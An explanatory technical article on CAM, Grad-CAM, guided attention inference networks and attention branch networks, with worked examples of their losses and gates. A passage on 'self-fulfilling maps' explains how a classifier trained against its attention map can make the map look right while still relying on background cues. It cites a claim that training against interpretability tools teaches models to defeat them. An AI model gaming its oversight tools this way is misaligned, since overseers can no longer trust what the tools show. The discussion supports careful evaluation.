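# Training image classifiers on their own attention maps: guided attention inference networks and attention branch networks

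## Attention maps and the idea of training on them

An attention map is a coarse grid of values laid over an image, meant to show where an image classifier found the evidence for its answer. High values over a dog's face suggest that the score for "dog" came mostly from the face. (These maps are different from the attention weights inside a transformer, the architecture behind language models.) Engineers usually compute attention maps after training to check the classifier. From 2018 on, some researchers used them during training. The guided attention inference network (GAIN) adds penalties computed from the map, called attention losses, to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The attention branch network (ABN) produces its own map and multiplies its internal features by it.

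### From feature maps to Grad-CAM

Both designs build on the convolutional neural network, which was the standard image classifier for years. A convolutional layer slides a filter (a small grid of weights) across its input and computes at every position how well the filter matches the patch beneath it. The results form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer with 500 filters produces 500 feature maps, also called channels. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input, so their filters respond to larger and more complex patterns. Their feature maps are also coarser. In VGG, a widely used network of the 2010s, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells.

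Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, treated each late feature map as a record of where one visual pattern occurs in the picture. From this they derived the class activation map, or CAM. Their method needs a network with a very simple ending. Global average pooling first reduces every feature map to a single number, its average over the grid. The score for a class is then a weighted sum of these numbers, with one weight per channel. Since both steps are sums, one can swap their order, weighting the channels at each cell first and adding up the cells afterwards. Leaving out the constant factor that comes from averaging:

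$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k\,A^k_{ij},\qquad y^c=\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, $w^c_k$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$, and $y^c$ is the class score. The grid $M^c$ is the CAM. Its cells add up to the class score, so each cell's value is its contribution to the score, although that value can depend on pixels well outside the patch the cell covers.

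To get this simple ending, Zhou and colleagues had to cut the last layers off existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases made classification 1 to 2 percent worse. The resulting networks could be used to draw boxes around objects without having been trained on any boxes. On the ImageNet localization test, their best network had an error of 37.1 percent with a hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network that was trained on boxes.

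Grad-CAM lifts the restriction on the network's ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, took the channel weights from gradients instead of reading them off the last layer. The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $Z$ cells of a channel to get the channel's weight, forms the weighted sum of the channels, and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

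$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is again the feature map of channel $k$, and $y^c$ is the class score. On a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as CAM requires, the gradient weights match the last layer's weights up to a constant, so CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM without the ReLU. On other networks, the gradient may differ from cell to cell, and its average only approximates what the remaining layers do.

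Suppose, for example, that the last layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and that the averaged gradients for the class "boat" are 0.5 for channel one and −0.25 for channel two. Activity in channel one then counts as evidence for "boat", and activity in channel two as evidence against it.

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

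The finished map has one bright cell and three dark ones, each dark for a different reason. The bottom right cell was empty in both channels. At the bottom left, both channels were active, but their contributions (1 and −1) cancelled. The top right cell had a value of −1, which was evidence against "boat", and the ReLU set it to zero. The cells add up to 1 before the ReLU and 2 after it, so the map no longer sums to the score as it would in CAM.

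Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only features that support the class. They expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture, and the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. These reasons concern locating objects, though, and evidence left out of the map can still determine which class the network chooses. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that something in the background may lower the scores of the other classes. That can change which class wins, but a heatmap for the winning class's score need not show the background at all.

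### Why researchers wanted to train on the maps

Grad-CAM was first used for diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. It did well on validation images but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test. The maps were bright over faces and hairstyles, so the researchers counted the training pictures and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, retrained the classifier, and reached 90 percent. They used the maps to find the problem and fixed it by changing the training data, without training the maps themselves.

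Training on the map was meant to fix two problems more directly. The first was that the maps covered too little of the object. A classifier needs only enough evidence to name the object, and Zhou and colleagues' maps for a breed of dog and for a hen highlighted the animal's head. The head is good evidence for the class, but it doesn't show the animal's full outline. Outlines mattered because people were using the maps to avoid drawing masks by hand (a mask marks which pixels belong to the object) for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced GAIN, begins its criticism with this problem, saying that a network trained only to classify produces maps that cover small parts of the object that strongly indicate its class.

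In segmentation, the shortfall is measured by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If the prediction is exactly the dog's head, and the head is a quarter of the dog, the score is 0.25. The mean over all classes is called the mIoU. Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin (2013) described intersection over union as the de facto standard, in use since 2008 in the PASCAL VOC competitions. Li and colleagues also used photographs from these competitions.

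On chest X-rays, plain maps tend to be too large, so the complaint about coverage does not apply there. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes from the maps of one common network and compared them with boxes marked by radiologists. The median CAM box had 5.92 times the marked area, and the median Grad-CAM box had 2.80 times. A box with 5.92 times the marked area cannot have an intersection over union above 0.17, wherever it is placed. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) likewise reports that maps for fluid around the lungs are diffuse and cover large parts of the scan. A loss that enlarges maps would help with dogs but hurt here, and newer medical proposals aim to restrict them. The loss in *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) penalizes Grad-CAM evidence outside the box for a finding,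 but it does not require the map to fill the box, since a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

The other motive was classifiers' reliance on background cues, which are things outside the object that appear with the label in the training images but not necessarily elsewhere. Boats are the usual example. Most photographs of boats contain water, so a classifier can do well in training by responding to water. Li and colleagues collected 50 pictures of water without boats and 50 of boats out of water. An ordinary network trained on PASCAL VOC predicted "boat" for 70 percent of the pictures of water alone. It recognized 42 percent of the boats out of water, compared with 83 percent in the benchmark's validation images. The test is small, but *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found the same reliance on background in another dataset, where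 classifiers used water and coasts as evidence for ships, and twigs and branches as evidence for birds.

An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because randomly splitting one collection into training and test images leaves the cue in both, and a classifier that depends on it scores well on both. In medicine, the cue can be invisible to the people building the system. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, describe COVID-19 datasets whose positive and negative X-rays came from different hospitals. An earlier study they cite could still identify the source of such images after deleting the lungs. Larger models also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which take images and text together, on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best of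 them often relied on such cues. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats links between objects and backgrounds as an open problem.

Rebalancing the data can reduce a classifier's reliance on a background cue, as in the example of the doctors and nurses. Li and colleagues object that it is often unclear how to rebalance a dataset, and slow to build a new one, whereas it is usually easy to mark the region that ought to matter. They argue that because attention maps reflect the areas that support a prediction, training the network to move its map onto the boat will make the prediction rely on the boat. This argument assumes that changing the map also changes what the prediction relies on.

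### The right place and the real reason

A pupil who has to answer a question about a text and underline the sentence that gives the answer might copy the answer from a neighbour, then underline the sentence a teacher would expect. The underlining would be in the right place, but it would give a false account of how the pupil got the answer, which came from the neighbour's sheet.

For attention maps, the first of these properties is localization, which is how well the bright area matches the object or a region that a person marked. The second is faithfulness, which is how well the map shows what the prediction depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to pick out every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A map can have either property without the other. For example, if a network labels a picture of empty sea as a boat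 and its map is bright over the waves, the map fails at localization but may be perfectly faithful. A faithful map of this kind is especially useful to an engineer because it shows that the network is relying on the waves.

Measuring localization takes only a mask or a box, so a good score may have little to do with the classifier. Qiu kept the size of each predicted box and changed only its position. For enlarged hearts, which appear in much the same place on every chest X-ray, putting the box in a fixed position was enough to get a perfect score.

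Testing whether a map is faithful to the network requires changing the image. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the patches' ranking by score change with their ranking in the map. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They correctly concluded that Grad-CAM did better than the alternatives, but the agreement was fairly loose even before anyone had trained a network on the map.

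Training can improve a map's localization without making it more faithful to the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain tumour classifier trained with a loss that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36 percent of scans, up from 27 percent. On three faithfulness tests that add or remove parts of the image, the new model did better than the old on one, worse on another and the same on the third. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and the loss never used the tumour masks, so it cannot establish whether the same is true of GAIN. It does show why a gain in overlap needs to be accompanied by a separate test of faithfulness.

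If the teacher now starts giving marks for underlining, the underlining will improve. Some pupils will read more carefully, but others will keep copying and just underline better, and the teacher can no longer tell them apart by their underlining. Training a network with an attention loss creates a similar problem. The network can lower the loss by learning to depend on the boat, but it may also be able to lower it by changing the quantities that go into the map while still depending on the water. Grad-CAM compresses the whole upper part of a network into one averaged weight per channel, so networks that work quite differently can produce the same map.

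A self-fulfilling map is one that looks right because a loss trained it to, whether or not the prediction depends on the region shown. Such a map may be faithful, but looking right is no longer evidence that it is. The central question about GAIN, ABN and their successors is therefore whether a map still provides evidence about the model once it has become a training target and, if not, what other evidence could replace it. In a similar dispute over language models, Byrnes (2026) accepts in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that straightforward training against a tool for reading a model's internals teaches the model to defeat the tool.

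Grad-CAM computes its map after the network has made its prediction, so discarding the map doesn't change the prediction. In the *Attention Branch Network* of Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), the network multiplies its features by the map before making its final prediction, so changing the map can change that prediction.

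## How the guided attention inference network trains its Grad-CAM map

GAIN adds no layers to the classifier. Li and colleagues took an existing network, VGG with weights pretrained on ImageNet, and changed only the loss that trains it. After training, the network still classifies a picture in one pass, without computing a map. Each training step sends a picture through the network twice, and the map determines the input to the second pass.

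### From the picture to the map

In the first pass, the network classifies an image $I$ in the ordinary way, producing one score per class. Photographs in PASCAL VOC often contain several kinds of object, so the classification loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

GAIN then computes a Grad-CAM map for each class listed in the image's training label, even if the network gave that class a low score. An image labeled "boat" and "person" gets two maps, and each goes through the remaining steps separately. To compute a map, GAIN runs a backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer. This pass is used only to get Grad-CAM's channel weights, and the network isn't updated after it.

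### Erasing the highlighted region

The next step removes the bright region from the picture. A hard threshold would do this most simply, erasing every cell above some value and keeping the rest. But a hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient could pass through it and the map could not learn from the result. GAIN uses a sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

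$$T(A^c)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k\,(A^c-\sigma)\big)},\qquad I^{*c}=I-T(A^c)\odot I$$

$A^c$ is the finished map for class $c$, $\sigma$ is the threshold, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids position by position. Li and colleagues use $\omega$ for both the steepness and the weight of a loss, but here $\omega$ is only the weight. The masked image $I^{*c}$ is almost blank where $T$ is near 1 and unchanged where $T$ is near 0.

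In an invented map with four cells, the boat's cabin has a value of 0.9, its hull 0.6, its mast 0.2, and the water beside it 0.1. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=10$, the values of $T$ are about 0.98, 0.73, 0.05 and 0.02. The masked image therefore loses nearly all of the cabin's intensity and about three quarters of the hull's, while the mast and the water are almost unchanged.

The masked image now goes through the same network, with the same weights. The attention mining loss is the score that a true class still gets after its own bright region has gone, averaged over the $n$ true classes in the picture:

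$$L_{am}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c s^c(I^{*c}),\qquad L_{self}=L_{cl}+\alpha L_{am}$$

$s^c(I^{*c})$ is the score for class $c$ on the masked image, and $L_{cl}$ is the classification loss from the first pass. Li and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in all their experiments. If the mast and the water give "boat" a score of 1.2, and the classification loss is 0.3, the total is 1.5. Li and colleagues call this total the self-guidance loss because it uses no information beyond the labels the classifier already had.

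### Why the map should widen

Suppose a classifier recognizes dogs mainly by their heads. The map is bright on the head, so the mask erases the head from the image before the second pass. If the network still gives "dog" a fairly high score, the body must contain evidence that the map left out. The mining loss is then high, and it falls if the map brightens over the body so that the mask erases the body too.

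A Grad-CAM map can be bright only where features that count towards the class are active. For the map to cover a dog's body, the network needs features that respond to legs and fur and increase the score for "dog". A classifier with a wider map should therefore use more of the animal. Other researchers had pursued the same goal by erasing the brightest region, running the process again on what remained, and combining the maps from all the rounds. Li and colleagues wanted a single network to produce the complete map after one training run.

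The mining loss's gradient at a cell depends on how much the pixels there contribute to the class score and how steep the sigmoid is at the cell's current value. The sigmoid's slope is $kT(1-T)$, which in the boat example is 0.18 for the cabin, 1.97 for the hull, 0.45 for the mast and 0.18 for the water. If all four cells contributed equally to the score, the half-erased hull would get a gradient eleven times as large as the cabin's. With $k=100$ the mask would be almost binary, but the slope at the mast would be about $10^{-11}$, so the loss could barely raise the map's value there.

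The gradient also reaches the network's weights directly through the second pass, so the loss can fall without any change to the map if the network stops recognizing dogs whose heads are masked out.

### Why it cannot tell a boat from the water

In the boat example, the masked image still contains the water cell. If water raises the score for "boat", the mining loss falls when the map brightens over the water, just as it does when the map brightens over the mast. The loss depends only on the score for the masked image, so it doesn't distinguish pixels of the object from pixels of its surroundings.

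The other term in the self-guidance loss, the classification loss, doesn't teach the network to distinguish the boat from the water either. It is computed on the whole, unmasked picture, so a map that spreads across the background doesn't increase it. Enough training pictures of empty sea could help, because the loss would rise when the network answered "boat" to them, but such pictures are rare where boats nearly always appear with water and water with boats. Li and colleagues acknowledge that self-guidance teaches the network to capture both the boat and the water around it, and that the network remains unable to move its attention away from the water, which is why it recognized only slightly more boats on land in their test.

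The same reasoning raises the question of why the map doesn't grow to cover the whole image. Li and colleagues state that optimizing the two losses together prevents the erasure of all pixels, but they give no derivation. They also address a possible conflict between the two passes, since one should score the true class highly and the other should not. In their experiments, training converged without trouble, and the total loss fell by around 90 percent after 1 epoch (one run through the training set) and 98 percent after 15. This shows that the optimization was stable, but it is little evidence of which parts of the image the map ended up covering.

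### Adding regions that people marked

Extended GAIN gives the network the information that the labels lack. Some of the training pictures come with a hand-drawn mask, and the external supervision loss is the squared difference between the map and that mask:

$$L_e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\,(A^c-H^c)^2,\qquad L_{ext}=L_{cl}+\alpha L_{am}+\omega L_e$$

$H^c$ is the mask for class $c$, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and Li and colleagues set $\omega=10$. In the boat example the target is 1, 1, 1, 0. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.205. The total loss becomes

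$$0.3+1\times1.2+10\times0.205=3.55$$

The table shows how strongly each loss acts to change each cell, measured by the slope of the loss at the current values. For the mining loss, we assume that each cell adds 1 to the "boat" score when fully visible.

| Cell | Map value | Share erased | Target | Mining loss | External supervision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 | up, 0.18 | up, 0.5 |
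| Hull | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1 | up, 1.97 | up, 2.0 |
| Mast | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | up, 0.45 | up, 4.0 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | up, 0.18 | down, 0.5 |

The two losses push the map in the same direction on the boat and in opposite directions on the water. The water cell has a map value of 0.1, where the external supervision loss pushes much harder. At 0.5, the two pushes would each be 2.5 and cancel, so the balance depends on the weights as well as the mask.

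It also depends on whether the loss adds up or averages the squared differences between the two grids' cells, which the published formula does not specify. The worked example averages them. On VGG's 14 by 14 grid, adding them up would make the loss 196 times as large, so a weight of 10 would have a much larger effect.

Drawing masks is slow, so Li and colleagues used them for only a small part of the data, which they put at 1 to 10 percent of the training labels. Their runs used between 200 and 1,464 masks alongside 10,582 labelled pictures, so the share in the largest run was closer to 14 percent. Pictures without a mask contribute only the classification and mining losses. All the passes share one set of weights, so what the network learns from pictures with masks also changes its maps, and possibly its predictions, for pictures without them.

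A target of 1 across the whole object requires the map to be as high on a plain stretch of hull as on the cabin, although the hull may help much less in recognizing a boat. This is sensible for segmentation, which aims to cover the object. For a classifier that should avoid background cues, it would be enough to keep the map's values low on the water.

### Bounding boxes in the journal version

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Attention Inference Network*, extended the method to bounding boxes, which take about one fifteenth of the time that masks take to draw. Since a box also takes in some background, the new loss does not simply fill it with ones but treats its inside and its outside differently:

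$$L_{bbox}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c\Big\{\big[(1-B^c)\odot A^c\big]^2+\big[B^c\odot(A^c-S)\big]^2\Big\}$$

$B^c$ is 1 inside the boxes for class $c$ and 0 outside. The first term pushes the map towards zero outside the boxes. The second term pulls the map inside the boxes towards $S$, a saliency map that estimates what stands out as foreground, regardless of class. The weight is again 10.

Suppose a box covers the cabin, hull and mast of the invented boat, and the saliency values there are 1, 0.8 and 0.3. The mean squared error is then 0.0175, compared with 0.205 for the hand-drawn mask. The difference comes mostly from the mast, whose target has dropped from 1 to 0.3. A thin mast against a bright sky may well get a low saliency value, and the network will then learn to give it low attention. The method saves drawing time by using a second model's estimate of the foreground, but that model's mistakes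 become part of the target.

Kashyap, Karargyris and colleagues (2020), in *Looking in the Right Place for Anomalies*, trained their classifier on images without hand-drawn boxes. They used GAIN with a ResNet-101, another common convolutional network, to decide whether a cloudy area on a chest X-ray was in the right or left lung. A language-processing program extracted locations such as "left lower lung zone" from radiologists' reports, and a separate network predicted a box from each X-ray and its location labels. These boxes were approximate targets, with a mean intersection over union of 0.544 against radiologists' boxes on validation images. The researchers kept the weights of 1 and 10 for the mining and external supervision losses but multiplied the classification loss by 5, which reduced the relative influence of both map losses.

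### Choices that the formulas leave open

Neither the conference paper nor the journal version gives values for the mask's threshold and steepness, so anyone rebuilding GAIN has to choose them, along with several other settings. The only value Li and colleagues give for $\omega$ is 10, and it applies to the external supervision loss. An independent PyTorch implementation, *gain.py*, defaults to 0.5 for the threshold and 10 for the steepness, the same values as in the boat example. It has no external supervision loss, so its variable "omega" is the steepness. These defaults are one programmer's choices and don't show what the original experiments used.

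A threshold of 0.5 is meaningful only if the scale of the map is fixed, because Grad-CAM values have no natural range. Schöttl (2020), in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, measured values between 1.029 and 1.358 for a normally trained ResNet-50 on a photograph of a dog. With the settings above, that raw map would erase more than 99 percent of the intensity everywhere in the picture. If a network's values peaked at 0.05, its masks would erase almost nothing.

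The usual remedy is min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. *gain.py* does this just before applying the sigmoid. This has the useful side effect that the mask can never erase the whole picture, because the darkest cell is always 0 and is therefore kept. But scaling also discards information. Schöttl trained a second network with a loss that makes Grad-CAM maps more concentrated, and on the same dog its values ran from 1.039 to 2.220. The brightest cell exceeded the darkest by 114 percent in this network and by 32 percent in the ordinary one, yet after scaling both maps run from 0 to 1. A nearly uniform map can therefore look like one with strong contrast, and a loss computed after scaling is unaffected by the difference.

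### Derivatives of derivatives

A less visible choice concerns the channel weights. Write the map before its ReLU as $\sum_m w_m F_m$, where $F_m$ is the feature map of channel $m$ and $w_m$ is its weight. A small change in the network then alters the map in two ways:

$$\Delta A\approx\sum_m w_m\,\Delta F_m+\sum_m F_m\,\Delta w_m$$

The first sum covers changes in where the channels are active, and the second covers changes in how much each channel matters for the class. Because $w_m$ is an averaged gradient, differentiating it with respect to the network's parameters requires second derivatives. To compute these, software must record the first backward pass and then differentiate through it.

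In the earlier worked example, a cell had a value of 2, the product of a channel weight of 0.5 and an activity of 4. Suppose lowering a loss requires raising this value to 3. If training treats the weight as a constant, the activity has to rise from 4 to 6, which can happen in that cell alone. If training can also change the weight, the weight could rise from 0.5 to 0.75 instead, which would change the map in every cell where the channel is active.

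*gain.py* treats the weights as constants. It runs the backward pass without recording it, so the map trains only the features. Schöttl differentiates through the weights and calls the result a second-order method. Li and colleagues say only that they do not update the parameters after obtaining the weights, which fits either approach. Two correct implementations of their equations may therefore train the network differently, which is a reason for caution when a later study compares its method with a reimplementation of GAIN.

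*gain.py* differs from the equations in other ways too. It passes the score on the masked image through a sigmoid, which keeps the mining loss between 0 and 1, whereas a raw score can fall below zero without limit. The mining loss of 1.2 in the boat example could therefore not occur in this program. Kashyap and colleagues also describe this term as a probability. When a picture has several true classes, the program makes one joint map for all of them instead of one map each. It also trains on the classification loss alone for roughly the first ten epochs. This is reasonable, because the map from a network that can't yet recognize boats is no use for deciding what to erase.

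### Which layer, and at what size

Li and colleagues take the map from the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM usually does, because that layer's features are specific enough to indicate objects and still have positions. With the usual 224 by 224 pixel input, VGG's map has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The map must be the same size as the image for the masking step, and the same size as a person's mask for the comparison, so one of the two grids has to be resized in each case.

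For masking, *gain.py* enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation. For external supervision with boxes, Li and colleagues shrink the box and the saliency map to the size of the attention map. *Lesion-Specific Prediction with Discriminator-Based Supervised Guided Attention Module Enabled GANs* (2022) applies GAIN's external supervision loss inside a system that generates brain scans. It instead enlarges the attention map to match the marked multiple sclerosis lesions before taking the squared difference.

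The choice between shrinking the mask and enlarging the map matters most for small targets. A lesion of 8 by 8 pixels fills a quarter of one VGG cell. Shrinking its mask by averaging gives that cell a target of 0.25, which no longer resembles a marked lesion. Enlarging the map keeps the sharp outline in the target, but a smoothly interpolated map cannot reproduce that outline, so some error will remain however well the network does. Taking the map from an earlier, finer layer would help with the outline, but that layer's features are less specific to the class.

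### What it costs

An ordinary training step has one forward pass and one backward pass. GAIN adds a backward pass from the class score to the last convolutional layer, then a second forward pass on the masked image and its corresponding backward pass. This roughly doubles the computation for an image with one true class, and each additional true class adds another masked image. Li and colleagues trained on one image at a time for 35 epochs, or about 370,000 steps.

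GAIN keeps training manageable by computing maps only for each image's true classes. Bassi and colleagues' ISNet penalizes background in a different kind of heatmap. The original version makes one heatmap for every class in the dataset, so that background evidence against the losing classes shows up too. Its training time therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes, and they had to redesign it to use one or two heatmaps per image.

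A loss on a Grad-CAM map slows training noticeably, even without a second forward pass. Schöttl reports that an epoch took 8 minutes 22 seconds with such a loss and 4 minutes 35 seconds without it. Running a separate backward pass for each picture would also mean 32 passes for a batch of 32. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, prove that one pass is enough. They add up the true-class scores of the whole batch and differentiate the sum. If the layers above the map process each picture independently, one picture's score does not depend on another's features, so each picture receives exactly the gradient it would have received alone. Batch normalization after the chosen layer would break this condition, because it rescales features using statistics from the whole batch. With this shortcut, training on three datasets took at most 5 percent longer for a small ResNet and between about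 30 and 73 percent longer for five other networks.

### Newer losses on the map

Recent methods mostly drop the masked second pass and keep a direct comparison with a marked region. They measure the mismatch in different ways, which affects which cells change most. Hundal and colleagues take the average map value outside the mask and subtract the average inside it. For the invented boat that is $0.1-0.567$, or about −0.47, and lower is better. This measure pushes every cell on the boat upward equally, whether bright or dark, while the squared difference in GAIN pushes hardest on the mast because it is furthest from its target.

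Hundal and colleagues designed this loss partly in response to methods that penalize only brightness outside the object. To compare the two losses, they used altered copies of the masks in place of maps. When they shrank the region inside the object, their loss rose steadily, but the penalty on outside brightness did not change. Both results follow from how the losses are defined, and whether ignoring changes inside the object is a fault depends on the purpose. Hundal and colleagues think a reliable decision should draw on the whole object, but they also cite researchers who think part of it is enough.

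*Learning to Look* (2025) scales the map and the target so that each sums to 1, then penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much two distributions differ. Only the map's relative values affect this loss, so doubling all of them changes nothing. If the target for the boat is 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01, the loss lowers the cabin's value, whereas GAIN's loss raises it. The cabin holds half of the map's total brightness and should hold a third. The last target value cannot be zero, because any brightness there would make the divergence infinite.

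The targets in *Learning to Look* come from a vision-language model instead of a person, so nobody has to draw them. Hundal and colleagues object to such targets. When they ran Grad-CAM on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, the resulting regions on photographs of pets and flowers were sometimes fragmented or in the wrong place. *Learning to Look* uses masks from WeCLIP+, though, so the objection may apply to it less strongly.

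An alternative that needs less computation is to supervise the plain average of the feature maps, without using gradients. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) tested this on networks that detect manufacturing defects. The average maps moved towards the defects in three of the four convolutional networks compared, but the Grad-CAM maps improved significantly in only one, a ResNet-50. In a ConvNeXt-T, the Grad-CAM localization score was the same with and without the new loss. The plain average ignores which channels matter for the class, so a network can shift its average map towards the defects without much change in its Grad-CAM map.

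### Transformer backbones

Li and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, whose features already form a grid. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, known as a token. Hundal and colleagues arrange these tokens into a grid in the order of their patches, with one channel for each number in the list, and apply Grad-CAM to it. The standard design, ViT, also has a class token that belongs to no patch, which they leave out. Their networks included ViT and two designs, SwinV2 and MaxViT, that need less rearrangement or none. The loss moved the maps of all three, so this kind of training also works on transformers. On the pet photographs, the overlap between map and mask in ViT rose from 7.9 to 79.9 percent.

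In every layer of a ViT, each token can take in information from all the others, so a late token at the mast's position may carry information about the water. The choice of layer also needs more care than in VGG. If the network classifies from the class token alone, the last layer's output patch tokens don't affect the score. Their gradients are zero, and so is the map, so the loss has to use a map computed from an earlier point in the network.

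Researchers don't agree on what Grad-CAM means for vision transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of the literature, found that some methods apply the gradients to the tokens' features, while others apply them to the attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token takes from the others. Some papers do not identify the layer or the part of the attention mechanism they used. A result for GAIN on a transformer therefore needs a fuller description of how Grad-CAM was computed than a result for GAIN on VGG.

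*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) supervises the attention weights themselves, in a model that answers questions about pictures. Its loss increases the weights from the answer's words to the relevant image patches. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, these weights are part of the model's computation, so changing them changes the information that reaches the answer.

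## How the attention branch network uses its map, and how people edit it

An attention branch network also uses its attention map in its computation. Fukui and colleagues built one by splitting an ordinary classifier in two and adding a branch at the split to produce the map. Training this network requires only image labels. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) then had people correct the maps by hand and trained the network to reproduce the corrected maps.

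### From the cut to the map

The lower half of the classifier becomes the feature extractor, which turns an image into a stack of feature maps. The upper half becomes the perception branch, which gives the final answer. It keeps its original layers, including VGG's fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every cell, so the network avoids the accuracy loss caused by CAM's simpler final layers. The new part, the attention branch, sits between the two halves.

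The attention branch begins with convolutional layers modelled on the classifier's upper layers. In a ResNet, the last group of layers normally moves its filters two cells at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. Fukui and colleagues moved them one cell at a time in the attention branch, so the map keeps the extractor's resolution, 14 by 14 cells for an ImageNet picture. For VGG, they replaced the fully connected layers with convolutions, because fully connected layers don't preserve a feature's location.

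Next comes a 1 by 1 convolution, which takes a weighted sum of the channels at each cell, using the same weights in every cell. This one has $K$ sets of weights, one per class, and produces $K$ class maps. From here the branch has two outputs. Global average pooling reduces each class map to its mean, and a softmax turns the $K$ means into class probabilities, so the branch makes a class prediction of its own. Separately, another 1 by 1 convolution combines the $K$ class maps into one, and a sigmoid squeezes its values into the range from 0 to 1:

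$$p_{att}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GAP}(F^1),\dots,\mathrm{GAP}(F^K)\big),\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,F^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$F^k$ is the class map for class $k$, GAP is global average pooling, $v_k$ is the weight of that class map in the final sum, and $b$ is an offset. $M$ is the attention map.

This map extends CAM, not Grad-CAM. In CAM, Zhou and colleagues averaged each channel before weighting it, and computed the map from the learned weights after training. Fukui and colleagues needed the map during training, so their branch weights the channels before averaging them, and its $K$ class maps are effectively CAMs.

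The final sum has no counterpart in CAM, which shows the evidence for one chosen class. The weights $v_k$ are the same for every picture, so the map is not specific to any class. On a photograph of a terrier with a seat belt, the map highlighted both, and a reader cannot tell from it which one supported the prediction.

Fukui and colleagues ruled out gradient-based maps because these require a backward pass. GAIN can use one because it needs maps only during training, but an attention branch network needs its map partway through every forward pass, even after training. Grad-CAM also needs a class score to start from, and the perception branch cannot compute its scores until it has the map.

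### Two gates

Multiplying the features by the map is called gating. Fukui and colleagues tried two versions:

$$g'_c=M\cdot g_c\qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_c=(1+M)\cdot g_c$$

Here $g_c$ is channel $c$ of the feature extractor's output, and $g'_c$ is what the perception branch receives. The same map multiplies every channel. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on both the boat and the water, and the map is 0.9 on the boat and 0.1 on the water.

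| Gate | Boat, map at 0.9 | Water, map at 0.1 | Water, map at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M\cdot g$ | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $(1+M)\cdot g$ | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2 |

After the plain gate, the boat's feature is nine times as strong as the water's, but after the $1+M$ gate it is only 1.7 times as strong. Since $M$ lies between 0 and 1, $1+M$ lies between 1 and 2, so this gate can at most double one cell relative to another and can never remove a feature. Fukui and colleagues made it the default because it keeps features in dark regions from falling to zero and gave slightly fewer errors in four of five networks.

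The default gate therefore lets the background through. Features in dark areas of the map keep their normal strength, so the network can still use them.

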